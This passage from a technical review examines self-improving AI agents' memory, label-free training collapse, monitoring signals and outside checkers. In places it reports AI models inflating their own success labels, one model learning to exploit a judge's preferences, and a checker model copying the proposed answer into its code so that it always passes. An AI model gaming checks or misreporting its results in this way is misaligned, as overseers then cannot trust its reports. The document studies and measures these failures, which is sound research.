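| New episodes stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
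| Those that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Storing only the episodes a model approved almost doubled the score on medical records but lowered it on driving. Xiong and colleagues also ran the driving agent with the same retrieved episodes but corrected outputs, to separate the effect of errors from the choice of episodes. The agent did better with corrected outputs, and the gap kept growing when it stored everything or relied on a model's approval.

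### When the agent misdiagnoses a failure

The payment example begins with a wrong explanation of a real failure. Zhu and colleagues measured the harm from such lessons using customer-service tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap. They ran the tasks 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Retrieved lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
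|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson strengthened an existing tendency. With 60 runs per condition, the margin of error on each difference is about 17 percentage points. The effect of correcting the lesson is clearly larger than that, but the effect of removing it is only slightly larger.

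*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analyzes logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, did household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On 16 of the 50 tasks that needed reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation.

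Dixit and colleagues then repeated the 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two on the first attempt, whereas the original runs were listed as taking seven and eight attempts. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, and the researchers concluded that these tasks were too hard for the model.

Their own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. The results table lists 2 to 14 attempts for each original run but counts none of the 16 tasks as solved. These attempts total 121, the same as the number of reflections, as they would if the agent reflected after every failure and stopped when it succeeded. If so, the agent failed without memory on ten tasks it had solved within ten attempts with memory, and memory helped more often than it hurt. It would also be odd for an agent to solve a task using notes about a different one, so the analysis may have matched some reflections to the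 wrong tasks.

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents on visual puzzles, gives clearer evidence that models misdiagnose their failures. In the puzzles it examined, the agent had run out of free holes and could no longer finish. All 24 summaries of these failures gave a different cause, such as a click that did not register. On retrying, agents with a memory of the failure usually chose a different first move, but 79% of retries reached the same dead end. No retry completed the level, with or without memory, so the notes neither caused the failures nor prevented them.

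### Lessons drawn from luck

An agent can also draw a bad lesson from an accurate record of a chance event. Suppose a fault in the payment system lets the forbidden certificate through. The agent may then store the certificate as a method that works.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested self-written lessons with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. For example, one tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. A model read about a previous run in which one tool had succeeded or failed by chance, then wrote a lesson using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that stores lessons from both successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model was given the full record, the result of the previous run, and one stored note, and then chose a tool.

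Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The effect was much larger for unlucky failures. After the better tool had failed, models switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note. In the example, one more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

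Some of this switching was reasonable. In half the tasks, the record did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool was broken. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points in those tasks and 4.2 points in the rest, where switching was clearly a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched after an unlucky failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time.

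The failure instructions may cause some of the switching, since they ask the writer to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. When Nakayashiki added a note asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the switching rate fell to 7.5%. A single instruction for both outcomes, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so it is unclear whether these instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken. The models also had a long record to check the lesson against, and an agent without one might be more easily misled by a lucky success.

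### Marking its own episodes as successes

Many systems store each episode with a label for whether it succeeded, and without an answer key the agent often has to assign the label itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

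They modelled what happens when an agent keeps reading and adding such episodes. Let $p$ be the share of trusted episodes that are wrong and $e$ the agent's error rate on new tasks. Then

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate when memory contains no wrong episodes, and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong episodes raise it. The agent approves a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its right ones.

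Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these values for an agent that turned questions into database queries, and found $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. If the memory starts with no wrong episodes and each round's episodes replace those from the round before, the predicted share of wrong episodes rises from 0 to 28%, then 39%, then 43%, and settles at 45%. The observed share was 42%. The errors build on each other but level off, at which point the agent's predicted error rate is 49%, up from 32%.

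The agent still did slightly better with self-graded memory than with none, answering 54.0% of 1,534 database questions correctly instead of 52.4%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a program marked suspicious episodes as failures. The program flagged queries that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that was not in the question, which suggested that the agent had copied the name from another episode. The program did not use the correct answers, but the agent was wrong in 90% of the episodes it flagged.

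### Beliefs that block their own correction

Suppose the agent overgeneralizes from the rejected payment and writes that certificates never work. It will stop trying them even for purchases where the rules allow them, so it will never see one accepted. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent that records that a software interface failed and is then less likely to try it again. The paper proposes storing each possible explanation with its probability, so that the agent still sees the alternatives when it decides what to do.

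Researchers who study human learning call this the hot stove effect. Suppose an interface works 80% of the time and 100 agents each try it once. Twenty see it fail, conclude that it never works and stop using it. The other 80 keep using it and learn the true rate. The average estimate is 64%, although every agent recorded its experience accurately. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias also arises when agents keep trying after a bad experience, but less often.

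*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested the effect of an agent's false belief by deleting it. The agent, which was among the worst in its group at building towers, had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Erasing every mention of this belief made its towers significantly taller.

False entries can also take over a store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write their conclusions into a store, read them later and never delete any. With frontier models, false entries took over in 85% of runs, although the researchers had predicted less than half. The synthetic test world made copying more likely than real questions did, so the researchers treat their result as an upper limit on the risk.

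However, agents do not always obey their notes. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that a research agent tried at least six times to train a model for 100 passes through its data, despite a written note that this had failed and should not be repeated. Ignoring a note could also lead an agent to discover that an old warning was false.

### Raw records compared with lessons

An agent can store what happened, what it concluded or both. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared these choices using three models and three benchmarks covering household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent practiced for ten rounds before being tested on new tasks. The records included the true outcome of each practice task.

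| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary lessons written when needed | 59.9% |

The title overstates the result, since every kind of memory was better on average than no memory. But adding stored lessons to the records lowered the score, so knowing the true outcomes did not make the lessons reliable. In the best system, the agent could write guidance for the current task and then discard it. Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent kept that guidance, and keeping it lowered success in all four comparisons. The loss was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where success fell from 54.7% to 26.7%.

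A bad lesson may persist after it is deleted because it influences the agent's actions, and the agent then draws the same lesson from the record of those actions. In most of six comparisons, a new lesson was more likely to be linked to poor results if the agent had produced the underlying records while using another lesson linked to poor results. This is only an association, and hard tasks could produce it without any error passing from one lesson to the next.

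### Where self-written memory helps

Zhu and colleagues found a large gain without using correct answers. In their execute-distill-verify method, two different models each attempt a practice task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the first two store only those they both approve. All three models receive some outside evidence, in the form of the task's rules and the responses from its tools, but they don't receive feedback on whether an attempt succeeded.

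The table compares this with simpler methods on new customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The trap rates come from the shop tasks only, and the ReasoningBank results come from the researchers' own adaptation of that system.

| How the agent builds its memory | Stored lessons that are traps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| Reflecting on one attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
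| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 11% | 81.1% |
| Execute-distill-verify | 5% | 85.1% |

Reflecting on a single attempt gained almost nothing, while comparing several attempts helped a lot. When a strategy fails in one attempt and works in another, the model can see a difference that isn't visible in either attempt alone. Only part of the gain came from using different models. On shop tasks repeated from practice, success rose from 82.2% without memory to 86.6% with one model in every role, and to 88.6% with three different models.

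*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether lessons prevent repeated mistakes. Of 185 tasks that an agent had previously got wrong, it solved 18.9% in all three later encounters when it stored lessons from repairing its mistakes, compared with 9.7% when it simply retried. Both versions had up to two full attempts per encounter, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

Results for skills are less encouraging. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent wrote skills for a task and a fresh agent then used them to attempt it. Across three setups, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while skills written by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills on the same benchmark. Skills written by people aren't always useful either. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found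 that agents rarely used some of them and that others taught things agents could already do.

### What each remedy adds

One remedy is to make the agent base each lesson on specific evidence. Dixit and colleagues used a program to extract the failed actions and the simulator's responses, then gave the agent these and the task description before it wrote its reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two without memory. An accurate note can't give the agent an ability it lacks. In the payment example, quoting the rejection would help only if the message included the rule or led the agent to look it up.

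Another option is to have a different model review each lesson, but the results seem to conflict. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, review raised the share of lessons that were correct from 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those approved. The two reviewers rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and 18% of the correct ones. When Asadolahi and colleagues had three GPT-5.4 models review Claude's factual answers, however, even their unanimous verdicts were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence was far more reliable. The results probably differ because the reviewers in the first study could compare each lesson with the rules and four records of what had happened, while the GPT-5.4 models had only their own knowledge. For example, a reviewer who sees only the advice to reorder the payment steps may find it sensible.

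Deleting entries that lead to poor results requires a reliable way to recognise poor results. Xiong and colleagues removed episodes whose average result was poor after at least five uses. When they judged results against the true answers, the deletions raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed good episodes. Even with a perfect judge, a bad entry can affect several tasks before the system deletes it.

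In all three of Xiong's storage comparisons, results were best when an episode was stored only after an outside check had confirmed its outcome. But a confirmed outcome doesn't confirm every lesson the agent draws from it. Suppose the agent follows its stored advice, reorders the steps and tries the certificate again. The system rejects the certificate, the agent pays by card, and the reservation goes through. The agent may credit the new order of steps and store that advice again, now backed by a confirmed success. Keeping the full record would at least let a later reader see that the reservation went through because the agent paid by card.

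## Noticing decline without an answer key

Without an answer key, an engineer can measure how often a model repeats the same answer to a question, how confident it is and how its answers change. But none of these measurements depends on which answer is correct. If 60 of 64 responses give the same answer, the level of agreement is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Such measurements can detect a decline only if wrong answers happen to come with some other visible change.

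### Two runs with matching rewards

Two of the 32-problem voting runs by He and colleagues show this limit. One used randomly drawn problems, and the other used problems on which the model's majority answer was usually wrong. The voting reward converged in both. He and colleagues describe the true reward on the random set as high, though it stays below 0.30 on their plot. On the other set, every label ended up wrong.

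The voting reward did not predict performance on other questions either. It rose both in the wrong-label run, which improved on other tests, and in the larger runs that collapsed.

### Gains that hide losses

Average accuracy can stay level while a model gets worse at questions it used to answer well. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% on 22 of 100 questions, the average drops by 13.2 points. A rise from 60% to 100% on 33 others cancels that drop.

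Gupta and Joshi report an example from label-free training in which 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. The figures come from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), which tracked individual questions while three models trained on their own majority votes. It compared each question's accuracy over the first three checkpoints with that over the last five. A question counted as lost if it started at 50% or higher and fell by more than 20 points, and as learned only if it rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

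These definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A question that falls from 80% to 55% counts as lost, but one that rises from 30% to 90% doesn't count as learned. According to the paper's tables, nearly four-fifths of the lost cases also came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MATH-500, where it lost 53.8% of the questions. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.8% on the same test.

The claim that accuracy held steady is harder to accept. Llama's accuracy on the questions it lost fell by 63 points on average, which alone should have cut its MATH-500 score by about 34 points. Almost no questions were in categories that could have offset this drop, yet the reported score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B have a smaller mismatch of the same kind. The reported scores may come from earlier checkpoints than the ones used to count losses. The study is therefore good evidence that voting can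 reduce accuracy on many questions, but weak evidence that a steady average hid the losses.

Pu and colleagues report a clearer case of a misleading average. In one set of self-play runs, they let a fixed share of the programs that failed the data gate's check through anyway, and rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself. With 40% of the failures admitted, the average score over a mixture of tests ended at 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. But accuracy at predicting program output, the task the model was practising, fell from about 0.14 to 0.004.

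The mixed average, which included easier questions and other tasks, fell below its starting value only when the gate admitted 70% of the failures. Pu and colleagues could see that 0.329 was poor because a run with a strict gate reached 0.619, a comparison that an engineer with a single run would not have.

The gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training gave an earlier warning, but measuring it required the real outputs. When the gate admitted just 5% of the failures, this gap jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while the final score on predicting outputs barely changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674. But in another run, where the gate was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%, the score at step 450 was 0.420 instead of 0.674.

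### Warning signs that need no labels

The table lists signals that an engineer can track without knowing any correct answers.

| Warning sign | What it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward close to its maximum | Collapse on a large, varied set of questions | A model can also reach it harmlessly on a small set |
| One answer to many unrelated questions | A habit of answering 1 to everything | Mistakes that differ between questions |
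| Falling entropy | Loss of variety | Entropy also falls when a model learns |
| Sudden change in answer length | Clipped answers or repeated phrases | Better solutions can also be shorter |
| Distance from the starting model | Unusually large changes | Improvement also moves a model |
| Different answers to a reworded question | Mistakes caused by wording | Misconceptions that survive rewording |
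| Disagreement with an earlier checkpoint | Any change in the answers | It doesn't show which version is right |
| Disagreement with another model family | Mistakes the other model doesn't make | Mistakes that both models make |

A high voting reward is most suspicious when the model is unlikely to be able to solve most of the problems. On the 17,000 DAPO problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to each problem were almost unanimous by step 180, and its reward accuracy was near zero by about step 200. The voting reward for versions of Qwen with more mathematical training stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. If a labelled sample shows that a model can solve about a third of the questions, near-perfect agreement on all of them is a reason to stop and check.

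Counting repeated answers is easy, but a normal count doesn't rule out decline. The small Transformer that Ding trained fell to chance accuracy even when its answers were balanced. The rewording test can also miss decline, since a model that gives the same answer to every question passes it perfectly.

Both falling and high entropy are hard to interpret. He et al. found that entropy fell with both majority voting and correct answers, though faster with majority voting. When they rewarded self-certainty and made sampling more random, entropy stayed high, but test scores were lower than with moderate randomness. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

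Distance from the starting model has no obvious safe limit. The 512-problem runs that collapsed had moved only about twice as far as the stable 32-problem run. That leaves a narrow margin for setting an alarm threshold, especially since a different model or learning rate would change both distances.

Answer length is most useful as a sign of decline when the engineer also reads some of the answers. Shorter answers may have been cut short, or they may only have lost some checks that added nothing, as with the models trained to judge their own solutions.

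Rewording a model's responses can also test the grader. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the grader scored individual reasoning steps, and rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of its reward gain. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from the wording of those steps.

### Disagreement and changing votes

Lin and colleagues propose tracking the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. In their runs, the flip rate rose while the vote was still split among several answers and fell as the model settled on one, often before test accuracy dropped. For the MATH-500 questions that Llama got wrong at the end, the correct answer was the majority answer in about 58% of early steps and in almost none of the final third.

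Some decline was inevitable in this group, because Lin and colleagues selected questions that ended up wrong. The flip rate also falls when a model settles on right answers, so it is a better sign that answers are becoming fixed than that they are correct. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to reduce or skip risky updates, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four tests from 42.3% to 45.5%. They report that this works best when the model starts with 30–70% accuracy and that the settings may need tuning for each dataset.

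The share of answers that differ from an earlier checkpoint's limits how far accuracy can have moved, and measuring it requires no labels. If each version gives one answer per question, only changed answers can affect accuracy, so when 4% of the answers differ, accuracy on that set can't have risen or fallen by more than 4 points. This measure doesn't show the direction of the change.

When two model families give different answers to a question, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. Agreement doesn't show that their answers are right, since both models can make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were so closely correlated.

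Tan and colleagues use disagreement between two copies of a model to find confident mistakes. Two of their three measures of reward error, noise and skew, require the true answers. The third, coupling, doesn't, but it is always 1 in ordinary majority voting, so tracking it during such a run provides no information.

A second model can also read the training outputs and look for suspicious behaviour. In another study that Gupta and Joshi survey, an auditing agent flagged all six runs in which a model had learned to exploit a judge's preferences. This is encouraging, but with only six runs, the true detection rate could still be only about 60%.

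### Eleven signals, one known decline

Tracking more internal signals may not help if they all improve together. Kakati (2026) tested this in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* on small image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. Kakati generated the pictures from three known quantities and, at each checkpoint, measured how well a simple program could recover those quantities from the features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved at first, then fell sharply and never returned to its peak.

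The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, kept falling through these declines. Kakati tracked it along with ten other label-free signals. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of the eleven signals were better for the declining runs than for the runs that hadn't declined. Even the best combinations of a signal and a standard alarm method, picked after the results were known, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten passes of the onset, and they also gave some false alarms.

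The checkpoint with the lowest loss was always at or after the onset. Choosing it lowered recovery by a median of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was no better than taking the last checkpoint.

The encoders didn't grade themselves, and most of the signals were specific to image features, so these detection rates don't apply directly to language models. A different training method on the same images produced no decline. The experiment is still a useful test of label-free monitoring because Kakati knew when each decline began. Most studies of self-training report signals from only a few runs and don't measure how often an alarm would have been right.

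### What the Model Collapse Step needs

He et al. use the timing of collapse to choose a model. They train each candidate on its own majority votes and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. The table compares this step with each model's gain on AIME 2024 from training with correct answers. The last column gives an alternative predictor, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

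| Model | Collapse step | Gain from training with correct answers (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Models that took longer to collapse also gained more. By these figures, the gain correlates at about 0.91 with the collapse step and 0.81 with the alternative. Seven models are too few to show that the difference between the two correlations is real.

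Reward accuracy compares each voting reward with the true reward, so computing it requires the correct answers to the training questions. He and colleagues state that the measure needs no correct answers, which contradicts their own definition. In a fully collapsed run, where every sample agrees and earns the reward, reward accuracy equals the share of answers that are right, so a fall below 1% means that fewer than one answer in a hundred is correct.

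Labels for a few hundred random training questions would be enough to detect such a large drop. An engineer could also record when the voting reward approaches 1, which needs no labels, but this method would have to be tested separately as a predictor.

The measure's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. With settings that speed up collapse, it used 1.19 billion tokens for the seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all with correct answers. The faster version seems less able to tell weak models apart, since three of the seven collapsed within 22 steps, whereas with the normal settings only two had collapsed before step 160.

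The Model Collapse Step can help someone choose a model for later training with an answer key, but it comes too late for deciding when to stop a self-rewarding run. By that step, the model has already lost almost all its accuracy on the training questions.

### How many labelled questions to keep

A small hidden test gives a much more reliable warning. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance variation) is 2.8 points with 200 questions and 1.3 points with 1,000. If each checkpoint gets a new set of questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.0 points with 200 questions per set and 1.8 points with 1,000.

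Using the same questions each time reduces this variation, because a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Only questions whose result changes affect the difference. If $l$ is the share that go from right to wrong, $g$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{l+g-(l-g)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 6.5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 3.5% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 points. If both tests use the same 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change is 1.0 point, a third of the fall. With 1,000 new questions each time, the fall would be less than twice the standard error. If both tests use the same 200 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a 3-point fall could easily be chance.

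### A monitoring procedure

1. Set aside about 1,000 labelled questions if possible. With 200, the test will reliably catch only declines of about six points or more. Include the tasks the loop is training, a few other tasks, and plenty of questions the model already gets right. Keep the questions and answers out of the training data, the prompts and any stored memory.
2. Get hidden labels for another 100 or 200 training questions, and use them only to check the pseudo-labels. In the experiments in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority labels kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply, so this check may give an earlier warning than the test score.
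3. Test the starting model twice with the same settings. Some questions will seem lost or gained just because sampling is random, and this shows how many to expect.
4. At each checkpoint, count the questions lost and gained, using the same threshold in both directions. Report each task separately. A group of 50 questions has a standard error of almost six points at 80% accuracy, but that is enough to notice the kind of collapse that Pu and colleagues found.
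5. Decide in advance what decline will stop the run. If 20 independent checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run would have a 64% chance of at least one. Repeated checks on the same questions aren't independent, but a threshold of three standard errors still keeps false alarms rare. Save earlier checkpoints so that the model can be restored.
6. Track the label-free signals between tests. If agreement jumps, answers shorten or one answer starts to dominate, run the labelled test early and read a sample of the outputs.

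When labels are expensive, it makes sense to use them on answers that changed between versions. Suppose an engineer compares the current model with an earlier one on 3,000 unlabelled questions and finds 150 different answers. Checking those 150 gives the exact change in accuracy on all 3,000, but not the accuracy itself, because some of the 2,850 unchanged answers may be wrong.

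## How much outside checking a loop needs

If a self-training loop collapses because it lacks an outside check, adding some checking should prevent the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tested this on three Qwen3 base models trained on the DAPO mathematics problems. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. In a second version, the researchers compared each majority vote with the answer key and skipped the questions where the vote was wrong. Training then stayed stable, even though the models never received a corrected answer.

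In these runs, wrong labels were the main cause of collapse. One weakness in this evidence is that skipping those questions also leaves an easier set, and Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse for three passes just by choosing easier questions.

### Labels for a fifth of the questions

Skipping every wrong vote requires a complete answer key. The same researchers therefore tried looking up the answers to only 20% of the questions, about 3,500 in each pass through the data, and using votes for the rest. When they chose the 20% at random, training still collapsed.

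Arithmetic explains part of this. If half the votes are wrong, labelling a random 20% of questions still leaves 40% of all questions with wrong labels. It also matters which errors the labels correct. In an early comparison, every method used its labels on questions with wrong votes, and choosing randomly among those questions still failed.

The researchers measured the value of a label by the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages, one computed from the majority vote and one from the answer key. For the model that answered 17 × 24 with 398 five times, 408 (the right answer) twice and 418 once, the distance is 5.3. If none of the eight answers had been right, the distance would be 2.8, because the key would only cancel the training towards 398. If the vote had been right, the distance would be zero. A label is therefore most valuable when the right answer is present but outvoted.

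Choosing questions by this distance largely prevented collapse, but computing it requires the correct answers. The researchers' practical method, CARE, estimates the distance with small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the split of the vote. CARE accepts the votes that look most reliable, requests labels where they seem likely to help most, and drops the other questions. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

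| Task | Model size (billions) | Before | Votes only | Votes and 20% random labels | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Puzzles | 1.7 | 0.8% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| Puzzles | 4 | 4.5% | 26.3% | 29.6% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
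| Puzzles | 8 | 12.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 91.0% | 92.7% |

Much of CARE's advantage comes from leaving questions out. For the two larger models, it labelled 20% of questions, accepted the vote on 25% and dropped the other 55%. For the smallest model on the puzzles, it accepted no votes, so that model matched full labelling by training on only the labelled fifth of the questions. Random selection also did better without the unlabelled questions. An engineer who can label a fifth of the questions should therefore try training on those alone before adding any votes. On mathematics, however, removing the accepted votes from CARE lowered all three models' scores.

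The 20% figure may not apply to other loops. These runs used two updates per batch, and He et al. found that splitting a batch into several updates causes collapse much sooner. A more stable voting loop might need fewer labels.

### Requiring a proof before rewarding the majority

A proof checker can confirm a model's most common answer without an answer key. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. A separate system translated the problem and the most common answer into Lean and tried to prove that the answer was right. If it succeeded, every response with that answer earned a reward. Checking one answer per problem took less computation than checking them all.

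The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Vote with proof | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95% | 32.64% | 35.40% | 35.56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01% | 30.92% | 31.85% | 31.53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48% | 41.42% | 43.90% | 43.90% |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B had equal averages, but the one trained with the key did better on the hardest mathematics. It scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 11.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 13.8% and 7.5% for the one trained with proofs. The proof-trained model made up for this mainly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 50.0% against 45.1%.

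About 15% of the answers the proof system accepted were wrong, and it failed to prove 12% of the right answers. A language-model judge missed only 4% of the right answers, but 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

When no proof is found, the method takes a second vote among the remaining answers. In the multiplication example, 398 has no proof, so 408 wins the second vote and its two samples receive an advantage of about +1.2. The lone 418 receives −2.3, and 398 stays close to zero. This works only because 408 came up more often than 418. With the counts reversed, the method would have trained the model towards 418 and away from the right answer.

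Giving no reward when a proof failed worked almost as well for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 43.2%, but worse for the two smaller models. A variant that rewarded the majority answer even without a proof scored 28.3% with the smallest model and 34.2% with the largest, well below plain voting. Chen, Fu and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unproved majority answer reinforces false agreement.

That can't explain the difference from plain voting. Under the paper's definitions, this variant rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, just as plain voting does. Unless the runs differed in some other way, gaps of 4 and 7 points arose under identical rewards. The proof requirement beat voting by less than 3 points on each model, so the runs should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of that gain.

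### A weak checker as a few extra votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) used a far less reliable checker. A small coding model read each solution and wrote a Python program to work out the answer independently. If the program's output matched the solution's answer, that answer counted as five votes instead of one.

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. It gives the same wrong answer ten times, the right answer eight times, and something else twice. The checker passes two of the ten wrong answers and four of the eight right ones.

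| Answer | Samples | Passed the check | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 10 | 2 | 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 |
| Right answer | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 |

The right answer now becomes the label, and all eight samples of it earn the reward, including the four that failed the check.

This method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Many of the 15 differences are within the variation between runs, and Liao and colleagues took some of the voting scores from the original paper instead of running both methods side by side. The consistent improvement is still good evidence that the extra votes helped.

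They did so even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker passed were right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figure was 25%, but the checker's other reported rates imply that only about 13% of that model's answers were right to begin with, so passing the check nearly doubled the chance that an answer was right. The rates also imply that the checker passed 52% of the right answers and 24% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a right answer gets 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one gets 1.9, so the right answer can be expected to win if it appears at least 63% as often as the leading wrong one.

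Discarding every answer that fails the check worked less well. Suppose 12 of 20 answers are right, but the checker can't turn the problem into working code and fails them all, while one wrong answer passes by chance. Discarding the failed answers leaves only the wrong one. If a passed answer instead counts as five votes, the right answer still wins by 12 to 5. The size of the weight mattered little. Doubling a passed answer's vote came within 0.4 points of multiplying it by five.

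The checker needs some competence. With a coding model of 0.5 billion parameters as the checker, the average score fell to 14.3%, from 15.7% under plain voting. The model often copied the proposed answer into a print statement, so the program's output matched the answer whether or not it was correct.

The trained model could also write the checking code itself, leaving Python as the only outside part. On AIME 2024, two of three models kept nearly all their gain this way. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only from 15.8% to 16.7%, compared with 20.8% when the separate coding model wrote the code.

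A stricter tool produced a much larger effect. On Knights and Knaves puzzles with two people, a small Qwen model scored 52.1% before training and 48.6% after training on votes. When Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, checked the answers, the model reached 78.5%.

### Why no single accuracy is enough

Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy threshold for judges from experiments with VerifyBench, a benchmark for graders. Judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved the trained model, while judges that were right 81% of the time or less left it worse than before training. The Python checker helped even though it was right only 73% to 75% of the time. It could only shift a vote, and in most cases it left the label unchanged.

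Accuracy is also a poor measure of a checker when right answers are rare. The Python checker would have been more accurate if it had rejected everything, yet its $J$ (the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted) was about 0.28.

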